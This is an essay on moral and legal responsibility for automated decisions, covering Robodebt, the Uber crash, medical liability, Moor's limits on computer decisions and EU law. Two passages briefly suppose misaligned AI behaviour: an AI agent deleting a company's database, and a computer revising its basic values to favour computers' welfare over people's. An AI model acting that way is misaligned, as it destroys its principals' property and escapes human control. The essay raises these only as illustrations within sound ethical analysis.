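Matthias saw the gap as a threat to both morality and the law, but he also described a case in which society accepts one. If a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and the public bears the cost. Taxes and insurance exist partly to spread such losses.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* extends this point by considering the purposes of blame. One is to prevent the same thing from happening again, but a programmer may be able to correct a faulty system without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, which other practices, such as a funeral, can do as well as punishment. The paper concludes that even a real gap in responsibility needn't be a moral disaster.

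The argument about prevention holds only if somebody makes the correction, and a company that never has to answer for its program's mistakes has less reason to look for them. The argument about respect is also incomplete, because a bereaved family may still want an explanation and an apology from someone with the standing to give them.

John Danaher, who warned about algocracy, argued in 2022 that some gaps in responsibility may even be welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, where every option does a serious wrong to someone. Letting a machine choose can spare a doctor that burden. This argument has some force if a public body has openly debated the rule the machine applies. Otherwise, the hospital may be hiding a choice that somebody made when writing the program.

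Patients can be compensated without anyone being blamed. New Zealand's public accident insurer pays for many injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring patients to prove fault. In return, patients generally can't sue for compensation. Under such a scheme, the patient with the bleed could get help even if philosophers never agreed on who was responsible, and the nurse's regulator could still examine whether she did her job.

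### The moral crumple zone

After a disaster, people usually blame someone, often whoever was closest to it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed display and a poor response to the first accident reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a classic example of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. Several people probably deserved blame, so the case differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody does.

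One operator testified that the machine produced many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patients' safety. She had got used to ignoring them and did not notice when the machine was set for an overdose. Investigators who looked only at what happened in the treatment room could easily have concluded that she was the cause.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal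 to close. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water. Many early accounts stressed operator error, although the panel had misled the operators.

A later case shows how unevenly the law can divide blame. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided the company wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

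Vasquez was partly to blame, since she had been looking at her phone instead of the road. Elish's idea can still apply to someone partly at fault, as long as her share of the blame is out of proportion to her control. Uber had decided to put one person in the car and had given her the kind of monitoring work that Bainbridge thought people can't do well for long. A doctor who has to sign 400 of a program's prescriptions a day is in a similar position, because her signature gives the hospital someone to blame if a prescription harms a patient.

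### A duty to make the job safe

Van den Hoven argued that users who must act on a system they can't question aren't morally responsible for the disasters that result. His remedy was to give them a duty that applies before the emergency. As Rooksby explains it, someone with a task is obliged to get it done and to do no harm in doing it, and also has a "meta-task responsibility" to see that conditions allow both. An air traffic controller who has no time to question her screen during an emergency could have asked weeks earlier how it had been tested. If she never asked, her ignorance is at best a partial excuse. As in the case of the driver with epilepsy, the question becomes what the person did earlier, when they still had a choice.

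Rooksby's objection starts with the example of a man who must feed his dog. He can reasonably be expected to keep his Saturdays free, learn which bus goes to the butcher and perhaps make sure the shop has what he needs. Some of these duties concern himself and others concern the world he relies on, but because he acts alone, nobody else can take care of the latter. In an organisation, a worker relies on colleagues, managers and equipment. If her meta-task responsibility covered all of these, she would have to check that everyone else was doing their job, and so would each of her colleagues.

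Rooksby argues that the duty to check colleagues and equipment falls first on the group as a whole, which can then assign it to particular people. She gives two reasons for not placing it on subordinates. The first is that it demands too much of them. Even the designers of an information system can't guarantee that it is free from error, and a user who hired an expert to check it couldn't assess the expert's work. The second is that checking is politically difficult. The system's output may depend on information that managers entered, so a junior employee who had to check it could find herself investigating her superiors for mistakes or lies.

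This seems right about who should do the checking, but Rooksby admits it may leave no obvious person to hold answerable after a disaster. An organisation can prevent that by naming someone in advance, such as a specialist who must test the dosing program each month. She also needs the authority to act on what she finds, or she becomes another crumple zone, blamed for failures she had no power to prevent.

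### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these ideas because its central rule was so simple that nobody could blame the failure on mysterious software. The Department of Human Services used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax office records generally covered much longer periods, often a full year. The scheme compared those records with what people had reported, and if the figures didn't match, the department asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the scheme spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

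An example with made-up rates shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to someone with no other income. The first $100 a person earns each fortnight doesn't affect the payment, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Mia is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no earnings and receives 13 × $500 = $6,500. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings while she was claiming.

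The averaging rule divides $26,000 by 26 and treats Mia as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. On that assumption her benefit should have been

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

a fortnight. The program concludes that she was overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and sends her a bill for $5,850.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that her income was steady. That assumption is least accurate for casual workers, students and people who move in and out of jobs, who are also especially likely to need benefits. Under the old process, staff looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for details. At its busiest, the new scheme generated about 20,000 notices a week. It also left people to disprove debts that the government had no proper evidence for.

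The government received several warnings. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised before the scheme began that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against such debts in 2017, but the government neither appealed nor changed course. That year Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department to explain what was going wrong. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the practice was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

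The scheme ended only after people took the government to court. Deanna Amato learned she supposedly owed about A$2,750 when the government took her tax refund. When officials eventually obtained her actual fortnightly income, the debt came to A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her original debt was invalid.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, a former minister for social services who later became prime minister, allowed the Cabinet to be misled by not asking why officials had stopped saying that the proposal needed a change in the law. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who had led the Department of Human Services, did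 nothing of substance when she encountered information that averaging was illegal. It heard from the families of people who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion at least, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It agreed to return that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay another A$112 million. In September 2025, after the claimants appealed based on evidence from the Royal Commission, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

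The people who ran the scheme have faced much milder consequences. In 2024 an inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Those still in their jobs faced penalties such as demotions, fines and reprimands, but the inquiry couldn't penalise those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its head hadn't properly removed himself from that decision despite a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the commission agreed to investigate.

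Robodebt had no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because identifiable officials could understand the averaging rule and stop using it at any time. Some of them also knew of advice that it was unlawful. But it took years, a Royal Commission and several further inquiries to establish who knew what, and most of the compensation comes from taxpayers, who include the people the scheme harmed. Spreading responsibility across two departments, several ministers and a chain of advisers can let officials avoid answering for a system, much as opacity can.

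The case also supports Rooksby against van den Hoven. Taylor did what a meta-task responsibility would require of a junior employee, but the scheme continued for more than two years because the people with the power to stop it were several levels above her. Gong's rule is harder to apply. The people who chose to automate the work deliberately gave up a safeguard, but the main benefit they expected was saving the government money. If credit for that saving counts as a personal benefit, the rule applies to them, but it would also apply to almost anyone who buys a system to save money.

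### Who pays along the supply chain?

Courts have to divide responsibility more precisely than philosophers do. In a typical medical case, they might have to consider the specialists who supplied the knowledge, the developer who built the system, the hospital that bought it and the clinician who used it.

The specialists whose knowledge goes into an expert system are usually the hardest to sue. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two Americans needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable, because product liability law didn't cover the ideas in a book and the publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which people use more like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.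 A specialist who explained how she treats infections is in the position of an author, unless she also undertook to test the finished program. The developer who turned her explanation into a program that calculates doses is closer to the maker of the chart, because people use the program as a tool.

A developer may be liable for careless design or for selling a defective product. Patients often struggle to prove either, because the evidence is in the company's files. A new European Union directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes this easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and doesn't require the injured person to show that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can sometimes presume that the product was defective.

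The hospital chooses where to use a system, who supervises it and when to install updates, so many failures involve its decisions as well as the developer's. Epic, for example, chose what its sepsis model would predict, but each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. Arkansas, not its supplier, chose to switch programs without first estimating how much this would cut people's home care.

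Contracts can undo a court's division of liability. Suppose the patient with the bleed wins $1 million, and the court finds the developer 60% responsible for an error in the dosing formula, the hospital 30% for failing to install a correction, and a doctor 10% for missing an obvious warning. If the hospital's contract includes an indemnification clause, a promise to cover the developer's losses, the hospital pays $900,000 and the developer pays nothing. This affects safety as well as fairness. If finding and fixing the error earlier would have cost the developer $400,000, avoiding a $600,000 share of the damages would have made it worthwhile. The clause removes that incentive, even though only the developer could have fixed the formula for every hospital at once.

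For the doctor, negligence generally depends on whether she met the standard of a competent colleague. As the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019, this encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. A doctor who follows a program's recommendation of an unusual dose may be liable if the patient is harmed, even if the program is right more often than she is. She is much safer legally if she gives the usual dose. As more doctors come to rely on such programs, the standard may shift, and a doctor could then be negligent for ignoring one.

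### The dispute over doctors' liability

American doctors are trying to change how this risk is divided. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies at its 2026 annual meeting under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. A report from its digital health centre, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, examines physicians' responsibility and accountability for patient care. The AMA followed this with a liability framework in late October. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that it covers decisions and actions involving AI as well as failures.

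Dividing liability this way fits the idea that people should answer for what they control, though the AMA represents doctors and has an interest in reducing their share. This division may also be hard to reconcile with the AMA's policy that a physician must oversee every use of AI, because a developer's lawyer can argue that the physician had the last chance to prevent the harm. That policy could then put doctors in the crumple zone, especially if their employers don't give them time to check the AI's output.

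Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that some doctors want legal protection from claims over AI mistakes. This would be fair to a doctor who followed a well-tested program and could not have recognised its error, but too generous to one who ignored signs of kidney failure on the same screen. It could also leave the patient with nobody to claim from, unless the law made the developer or the hospital liable or set up a common fund to pay for such injuries.

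The problem gets harder when a system acts before anyone sees its decision. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) use the title phrase to mean that AI systems can take consequential actions faster than society can assign responsibility or repair the harm. They see three causes: many parties contribute to an outcome but none controls all of it, the systems act too quickly for people to intervene, and the law, which developed around sequential human decisions, has gaps where these systems fail in new ways. They add that regulators have been retreating, since the European Union has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability and delayed much of the enforcement of its AI Act. The new product rules partly fill the legal gap, but they mainly help people with a claim against a manufacturer.

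Medsker and Virmani don't think this puts AI beyond human responsibility. They trace some of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a machine that works without step-by-step instructions, while many philosophers, following Kant, use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, people designed its training, gave it permission to delete things and decided to let it run, though saying that it acted autonomously can make it seem that nobody was responsible. A hospital that lets a system renew prescriptions has made similar choices, and it could record who made each one before any patient is harmed.

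## Are there decisions no system should make, however much it knows?

Suppose a hospital has tested its program thoroughly, made someone accountable for it, and found that it decides better than any of the doctors. Some people would still refuse to let it decide, because they think certain decisions belong to people. Their objection doesn't depend on the program making mistakes, so a better record can't answer it.

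### Weizenbaum and the informed outsider

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made this objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, an early program that held typed conversations, and had seen people treat it as if it were human. He accepted that computers could make the decisions of a judge or a psychiatrist and might sometimes get them right, but he thought they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared the computer to an outsider in a foreign culture, whose reasons don't fit the situation. He called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

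Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat the people of a remote community better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may give good advice on infections without ever having had one. Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If he meant the computer's internal workings, we accept decisions from other people without knowing how their brains produce them. If he meant the reasons it could offer, we would have to see them before we could reject them. Moor imagined a computer that supported its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. He saw no proof that such a computer was impossible, though he didn't predict that there would be one.

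Moor makes the stronger argument about competence, and language models have made his imaginary judge much less far-fetched than it was in 1979. But Weizenbaum had said that computers ought not to be given these tasks even when their answers are correct. A foreign scholar might know French law better than most French judges, and the French could still reasonably want judges who live under that law. This objection is about who has the right to decide, much like Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss. Moor allowed that there may be good reasons to deny an outsider the power to decide, but he didn't explore them in his reply.

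### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor did look for a general rule about which decisions to keep from computers, and he tried three that sound plausible.

Moor thought that if computers made medical decisions far better than people do, the lives saved would matter more than people's wish to make those decisions themselves. In other cases, that wish may be a reason for computers never to decide. If a computer chose which shoe you put on first each morning, it might choose perfectly well and still make your life worse.

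Moor argued that it is sometimes acceptable for computers to make decisions that people make more competently. His examples were certain factory jobs and long space flights, where sparing people the tedium or danger can be worth somewhat worse decisions.

The rule that seemed most reasonable to Moor, given how many stories end with machines enslaving their makers, was that computers should never make decisions people can't override. But he offered the counterexample of computer-driven cars that are safer only as long as nobody takes over the driving. He argued that it would be right to lock the controls of such cars.

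In each case Moor shows that good enough consequences can outweigh the rule. This is a fair way to refute a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions, but it won't persuade someone who, like Weizenbaum, doesn't think consequences decide the question.

The philosopher Arthur Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), defended a version of the third rule by separating the power to override a particular decision from the power to review the whole arrangement and end it. A pilot shouldn't take over from a reliable autopilot just because he thinks he could save 5% of the fuel. He should take over if the plane is flying straight at a mountain, because a system that is more reliable overall can still be less reliable in an emergency that anyone would recognise. The airline could guard against a confused pilot by requiring two crew members to agree before overriding the autopilot.

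Kuflik accepted that sometimes, as perhaps with Moor's cars, people should give up even this emergency override. They would still have to check the cars' record from time to time and be able to take them off the road. He compared this to a patient who can sensibly follow a doctor's advice for years without checking it, but should stop if the doctor turns up drunk and prescribes something bizarre. Kuflik doubted that he and Moor really disagreed, because Moor also thought people had a continuing duty to ask how competent a computer is and why it should decide. Kuflik would also refuse to give a human expert authority that nobody could withdraw, so his position isn't a prejudice against machines.

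### Basic values and a triage rule

Moor accepted one firm limit, which is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which should take priority. His examples include promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. We judge other decisions by these values, and we have no further values by which to judge a change in them. A computer free to change them might put computers' welfare above people's. Moor thought we would lose very little by this limit, because people rarely decide to change their basic values.

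Deborah Johnson, who works on computer ethics at the University of Virginia, disagrees. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she suggests that the limit is impossible to keep because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computers' decisions.

A rule for triage, which means deciding who gets treatment when there isn't enough for everyone, shows how this can happen. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients. Ana is 30 and can expect another 50 years if she survives. The bed would raise her chance of survival from 20% to 60%. Ben is 70 and can expect another 12 years. The bed would raise his chance from 10% to 80%. A program gives each patient the score

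increase in chance of survival × (k + years left),

where k is the number of years that saving a life counts for in itself, however long the person then lives. The scores are

Ana: 0.4 × (k + 50)

Ben: 0.7 × (k + 12).

If k is 0, Ana wins by 20 to 8.4. If k is 60, Ben wins by 50.4 to 44. The scores are equal when k is about 39. Two doctors could agree on every medical fact about these patients and still disagree about who should get the bed. They could not find the right value of k by collecting more data. Leaving k out of the formula would still be a choice, because it is the same as setting k to 0.

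Fairness makes the choice harder. People in poor districts often have fewer years left to live than richer people of the same age, so a rule that counts years will tend to favour richer patients. Tossing a coin would give Ana and Ben an equal chance. But on average it would save 0.55 lives, compared with 0.7 if Ben got the bed, and add 14.2 years of life, compared with 20 if Ana got it.

Moor could answer that people should choose k and let the computer do the arithmetic. This works if they know there is a choice to make. But suppose developers train a program to predict how much a bed would improve each patient's chance of being alive in a year. It will rank Ben first because it counts lives but not the years that follow. The developers may have picked that target just because hospitals record it. If a language model reads both files and recommends a patient, its recommendations will also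 give some relative weight to lives and years. Perhaps nobody chose that weighting, and the hospital could estimate it only by testing the model on many pairs of patients.

Priorities among values therefore come up in everyday decisions, not only when a society rethinks what it cares about. Nearly everyone agrees that hospitals should save lives and treat people fairly, but that doesn't determine k. The same is true outside medicine. Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives the example of a bank that tunes its credit program to avoid risky borrowers, even if the program then turns away many people who would have repaid.

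Moor's limit can still hold in a weaker form. People can't keep values out of a program's decisions, but they can set the priorities they know about, publish them, test for ones they didn't intend, and keep the power to change them. For instance, an elected health board could debate k in public and revise it.

*What machines shouldn't do* argues for a stricter limit, that machines should not make evaluations at all. One reason it gives is that we judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which today's AI can't supply. Language models do state considerations, and a board can assess these on their merits, though they may not be what produced the answer. The other reason, that machines making evaluations could change our values, is harder to dismiss. If every hospital used the same ranking for 20 years, young doctors might start to treat its value of k as a medical fact.

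### Tasks that lose their point

Kuflik also argued that some tasks are worth doing only if we do them ourselves. He imagined a program called Gift-Perfect. You type "birthday gift for Mom", and it works out what she would like, orders it and pays from your account. She may get a better present than you would have found, but she won't have a sign that you thought about her. Effort alone doesn't show that thought, because someone can go to great trouble to find a present that he would like himself. A crossword is a simpler case, because a program that fills it in faster is no use to a person who wanted to solve it.

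Kuflik concluded that people need to use their own abilities and respond to one another, and that nobody else can do this for them. The philosopher James Lenman made a related argument in a 2001 essay that Weckert (2007) included in *Computer Ethics*. He imagined a future in which a computer has composed 24 million hours of superb music and composing is no longer a profession. Listeners would have more great music than anyone could hear, but Lenman thought they would have lost something, because people need to help meet one another's needs.

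How far this applies to expert systems depends on what the person affected wants from the decision. A patient with pneumonia wants the right antibiotic, and it matters little to her who picks it. A patient deciding whether to have another round of chemotherapy may also want to make the choice herself, because how she spends her last year is part of living her own life. Under Kuflik's argument, she has a claim to make that decision, but her doctor has a much weaker one. Enjoying diagnosis doesn't entitle a doctor to do it if the patient would be worse off.

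### Judges and the people they sentence

Thompson thought a criminal judge's job would be the hardest to hand over. Legal knowledge and general intelligence wouldn't be enough, because a judge must also recognise the responsibility that comes with the role. A judge who sends someone to prison has to live with having done so, and Thompson believed this affects the judge's decisions in a crucial way that nobody can fully describe. The judge also lives a human life, as the defendant does, which helps her temper justice with mercy.

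The University of Oxford's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* makes a similar point about consciousness. A computer might store the fact that torture is wrong, but if it had never felt pain, it couldn't fully understand how serious that wrong is. On this view, its decisions would differ in nature from a person's, but they wouldn't necessarily be morally worse.

Thompson's argument mixes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a sense of responsibility leads to better sentences, which researchers could in principle test by comparing a program's sentences with those of good judges. A program that learned from merciful judges might be as lenient as they are in the same cases without feeling anything. The second claim is that a convicted person deserves to have a human being decide, and comparing sentences could not refute that.

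Susienka defends the second claim. She argues that in high-stakes cases someone must "bear the moral weight" of a decision, even a correct one. That person must endorse the decision as her own, knowing what it will mean for the life of the person it affects. An official who reads out the sentence a program has chosen for a defendant doesn't do that. According to Susienka, he denies the defendant recognition respect, Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed simply as moral agents.

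She also thinks the people who hand over such decisions lose something. Following the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, she argues that a judge who must apply a law to one person after another keeps having to ask whether the law is right, while a program would apply a harsh sentencing law 5,000 times without starting to doubt it.

Real judges may fall short of this ideal. One who hears dozens of cases in a morning may feel little of the weight, and a defendant might well prefer a fair three-year sentence from a machine to a five-year sentence from a judge who looked him in the eye. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment in court may want an AI judge, and doesn't think we should stop them. She also argues that a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, and that probabilities provide no information about any individual. The last claim is too strong. If 60% of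 similar offenders commit another crime, that is some evidence about whether this one will, and a judge's own hunches also come from past cases.

A prediction that an offender will commit another crime is not evidence of what he deserves. A court could let a program predict reoffending and leave the amount of punishment to a judge, but the two tasks are hard to keep separate in practice. Susienka says that COMPAS, one such program, was meant to be one aid among several but has often become the whole basis for decisions.

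Her argument seems strongest for serious punishment, because a sentence condemns someone on behalf of a community, and it is doubtful that a program can condemn anyone. The argument is much weaker for a parking fine.

### Launching nuclear weapons

The reasons for reserving judges' decisions for people mostly don't apply to launching nuclear weapons, even though that looks like an obvious decision to reserve for people too. No officer can show individual respect to the millions of people a missile strike would kill. Kuflik's argument about presents and crosswords is clearly also irrelevant here.

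A better reason is that nobody could correct a mistake. Regulators can watch Moor's driverless cars over millions of journeys and withdraw a bad model after a few crashes. A launch system has no comparable record, and withdrawing its authority after it has mistakenly started a war would be too late. An officer's dread of the consequences may also be useful, because it gives him a strong motive to wait for more evidence.

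Kuflik noted that Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel in Russia's missile forces, had publicly denied in 1994 that his country had a computerised system to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Yarynich said the task belonged to a crew deep underground, subject to a three-part system of checks. Kuflik thought Yarynich was right to be uneasy about a weapons system that left no room for human reconsideration.

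But keeping a person in charge doesn't solve the problem if there is no time to think. Thompson doubted that any person, machine or combination of the two could rationally be required to work out whether an attack was real and launch a response, all within eight minutes. If he was right, taking the decision away from computers isn't enough, and governments need a policy under which nobody has to make it that quickly.

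### Who should choose the treatment?

The physicians Parsons and Rodman argued in October 2026 that doctors should keep treatment decisions even where AI diagnoses better. They think good medicine often departs from the technically correct answer. According to UVA Research News, they hold that someone must be accountable for each departure, and that a doctor who will be accountable weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

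Parsons and Rodman add the condition that the doctor must still reason about the decision and have a stake in its outcome. Their argument therefore does not support a hospital where one doctor signs 400 of a program's prescriptions a day.

A stake in the outcome can also distort a decision. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that the patient doesn't need. The patient has the greatest stake, because they have to live with the result. If treatment decisions depend on which risks someone is willing to accept, the patient seems to have the best claim to make them, with whatever help is most useful. That help will often include a good doctor, because patients may need someone to explain the options, notice that they are frightened, or disagree with them.

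Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, explains why a machine may be a poor substitute for a health professional. A patient who has just left hospital, for example, might get automated messages asking about pain and fever. The system may catch a warning sign, but no professional is there to notice what she leaves out or to answer for misunderstanding her. Wagner accepts AI that helps clinicians as long as they remain answerable. He also cites an experiment by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues in which patients given a scenario with AI alone reported less trust and satisfaction than those whose scenario included a physician. The experiment measured patients' expectations, which may change as they get used to such care, rather than its effect on their health.

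The American Medical Association takes much the same position. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports on a framework in which the association insists that doctors remain central to care. As in the dispute over liability, its members have an interest in the answer, which is a reason to ask who would be worse off if everyone followed its advice.

### The cost of refusing

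Moor thought that life could become less humane if computers made decisions that people should make, or if people made decisions that computers should make. The second danger is easy to overlook because a human decision seems like the safe choice.

Suppose a health service treats 20,000 seriously ill patients a year. When doctors choose the treatment, 2% of the patients die, and when a program chooses, 1.5% die. Letting only doctors choose would then lead to 400 deaths a year instead of 300. Anyone who defends that policy on grounds of dignity or accountability has to explain why these justify 100 more deaths a year, mostly of people who had no say in the policy.

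Having a doctor decide instead of the program adds 1 in 200 to a patient's risk of death. Some people would accept that risk to have a doctor decide whether to amputate a leg, but very few would accept it to have a doctor choose an antibiotic. The service could let patients choose. If 4,000 of them chose a doctor, there would be about 20 extra deaths a year, all among people who had accepted the risk. Requiring a doctor for everyone would add about 80 more deaths among the 16,000 who would have preferred the program.

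Letting patients choose is fair only if they know the risks and can get a doctor as easily as they can get the program. Otherwise richer patients may end up with doctors and poorer ones with software, whatever they prefer. Individual choice also doesn't work for triage, because one patient can't consent on another's behalf. In court, a defendant's choice of judge would also affect victims and the public.

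Dividing a decision may often let people keep the final choice and still get most of the benefit of a program's knowledge. In medicine, for example, the program estimates what each treatment is likely to do, and the patient decides with her doctor which result she wants. Suppose an operation gives a singer with throat cancer a 90% chance of surviving five years but will destroy her voice, while radiotherapy gives her an 80% chance and will probably save it. The program's estimates may be more accurate than any surgeon's, and a doctor who overruled them on a hunch would probably do harm. But the lower chance of survival would not make it a mistake for her to choose radiotherapy to keep her voice.

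If she chose radiotherapy and died, anyone comparing the 400 deaths with the 300 would count her death as a failure of human decision-making. Before concluding that doctors' decisions cause 100 extra deaths a year, the health service would need to find out how many of the patients who died had understood the risk and chosen it.

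## What do laws require before a system may decide?

Lawmakers have tried four main approaches to regulating decisions made by programs. The European Union's data protection law gives rights to the person affected, while its AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of a system. California reserves some decisions for licensed professionals. Australian statutes expressly let a computer make certain decisions. Utah's prescribing pilots combine elements of several of these approaches and hand over the decision to the program in stages.

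### Rights for the person affected

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only when automated processing alone produces a decision about an individual and that decision has legal or similarly serious effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

Under the three exceptions in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, an organisation may let a program decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, adds that the safeguards may include a right to human intervention. For contracts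 and consent, Article 22 also requires the organisation to let people give their view and contest the result. The conditions for using health data are stricter.

Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links the rule to human dignity because the rule protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. Susienka's argument about judges rests on a similar idea. But EU lawmakers included an exception for consent, which mostly leaves individuals to decide how much this matters.

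The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to leave a loophole. If a company sells credit scores and a bank employee issues the refusals, the company can claim that it only supplies information, and the bank can claim that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after getting information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score, the company described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret.

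The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank would have to explain its refusal without knowing how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to tell the applicant.

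The same score can therefore be a decision at one bank and advice at another. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and another refuses 60 because its staff look at payslips and savings. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score. The second is harder to classify because the court set no percentage. This fits the distinction between the ability to decide and the power to decide, because the lender determines how much power the score has. That is awkward for SCHUFA, since its legal duties depend partly on how lenders use its scores.

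The British law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. This matters because people often don't know that a program refused them. But the ruling didn't settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The South African law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption covered credit scoring.

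In February 2025 the Court of Justice added to the duty to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must review the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

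In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The draft listed the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and treated a decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. Member states began negotiating over the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change.

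According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but Britain has replaced its version with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new British rules, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond, and provide human review on request. The stricter limits now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated under these rules unless there was "meaningful human involvement", and a doctor's approval of a file in 1.2 seconds should not meet that standard.

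Such rights work best for people who know what the program got wrong about them, and are weaker against a fault that shows up only across many people. A Black patient whom Optum's program passed over could have obtained her score, an explanation of it and a staff review, but she would not have learned from them that equally ill white patients were getting higher scores.

### Duties on those who build and use the system

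The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes requirements that apply whether or not anyone has complained. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness, their eligibility for public benefits, or how urgently they need emergency care. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is running.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

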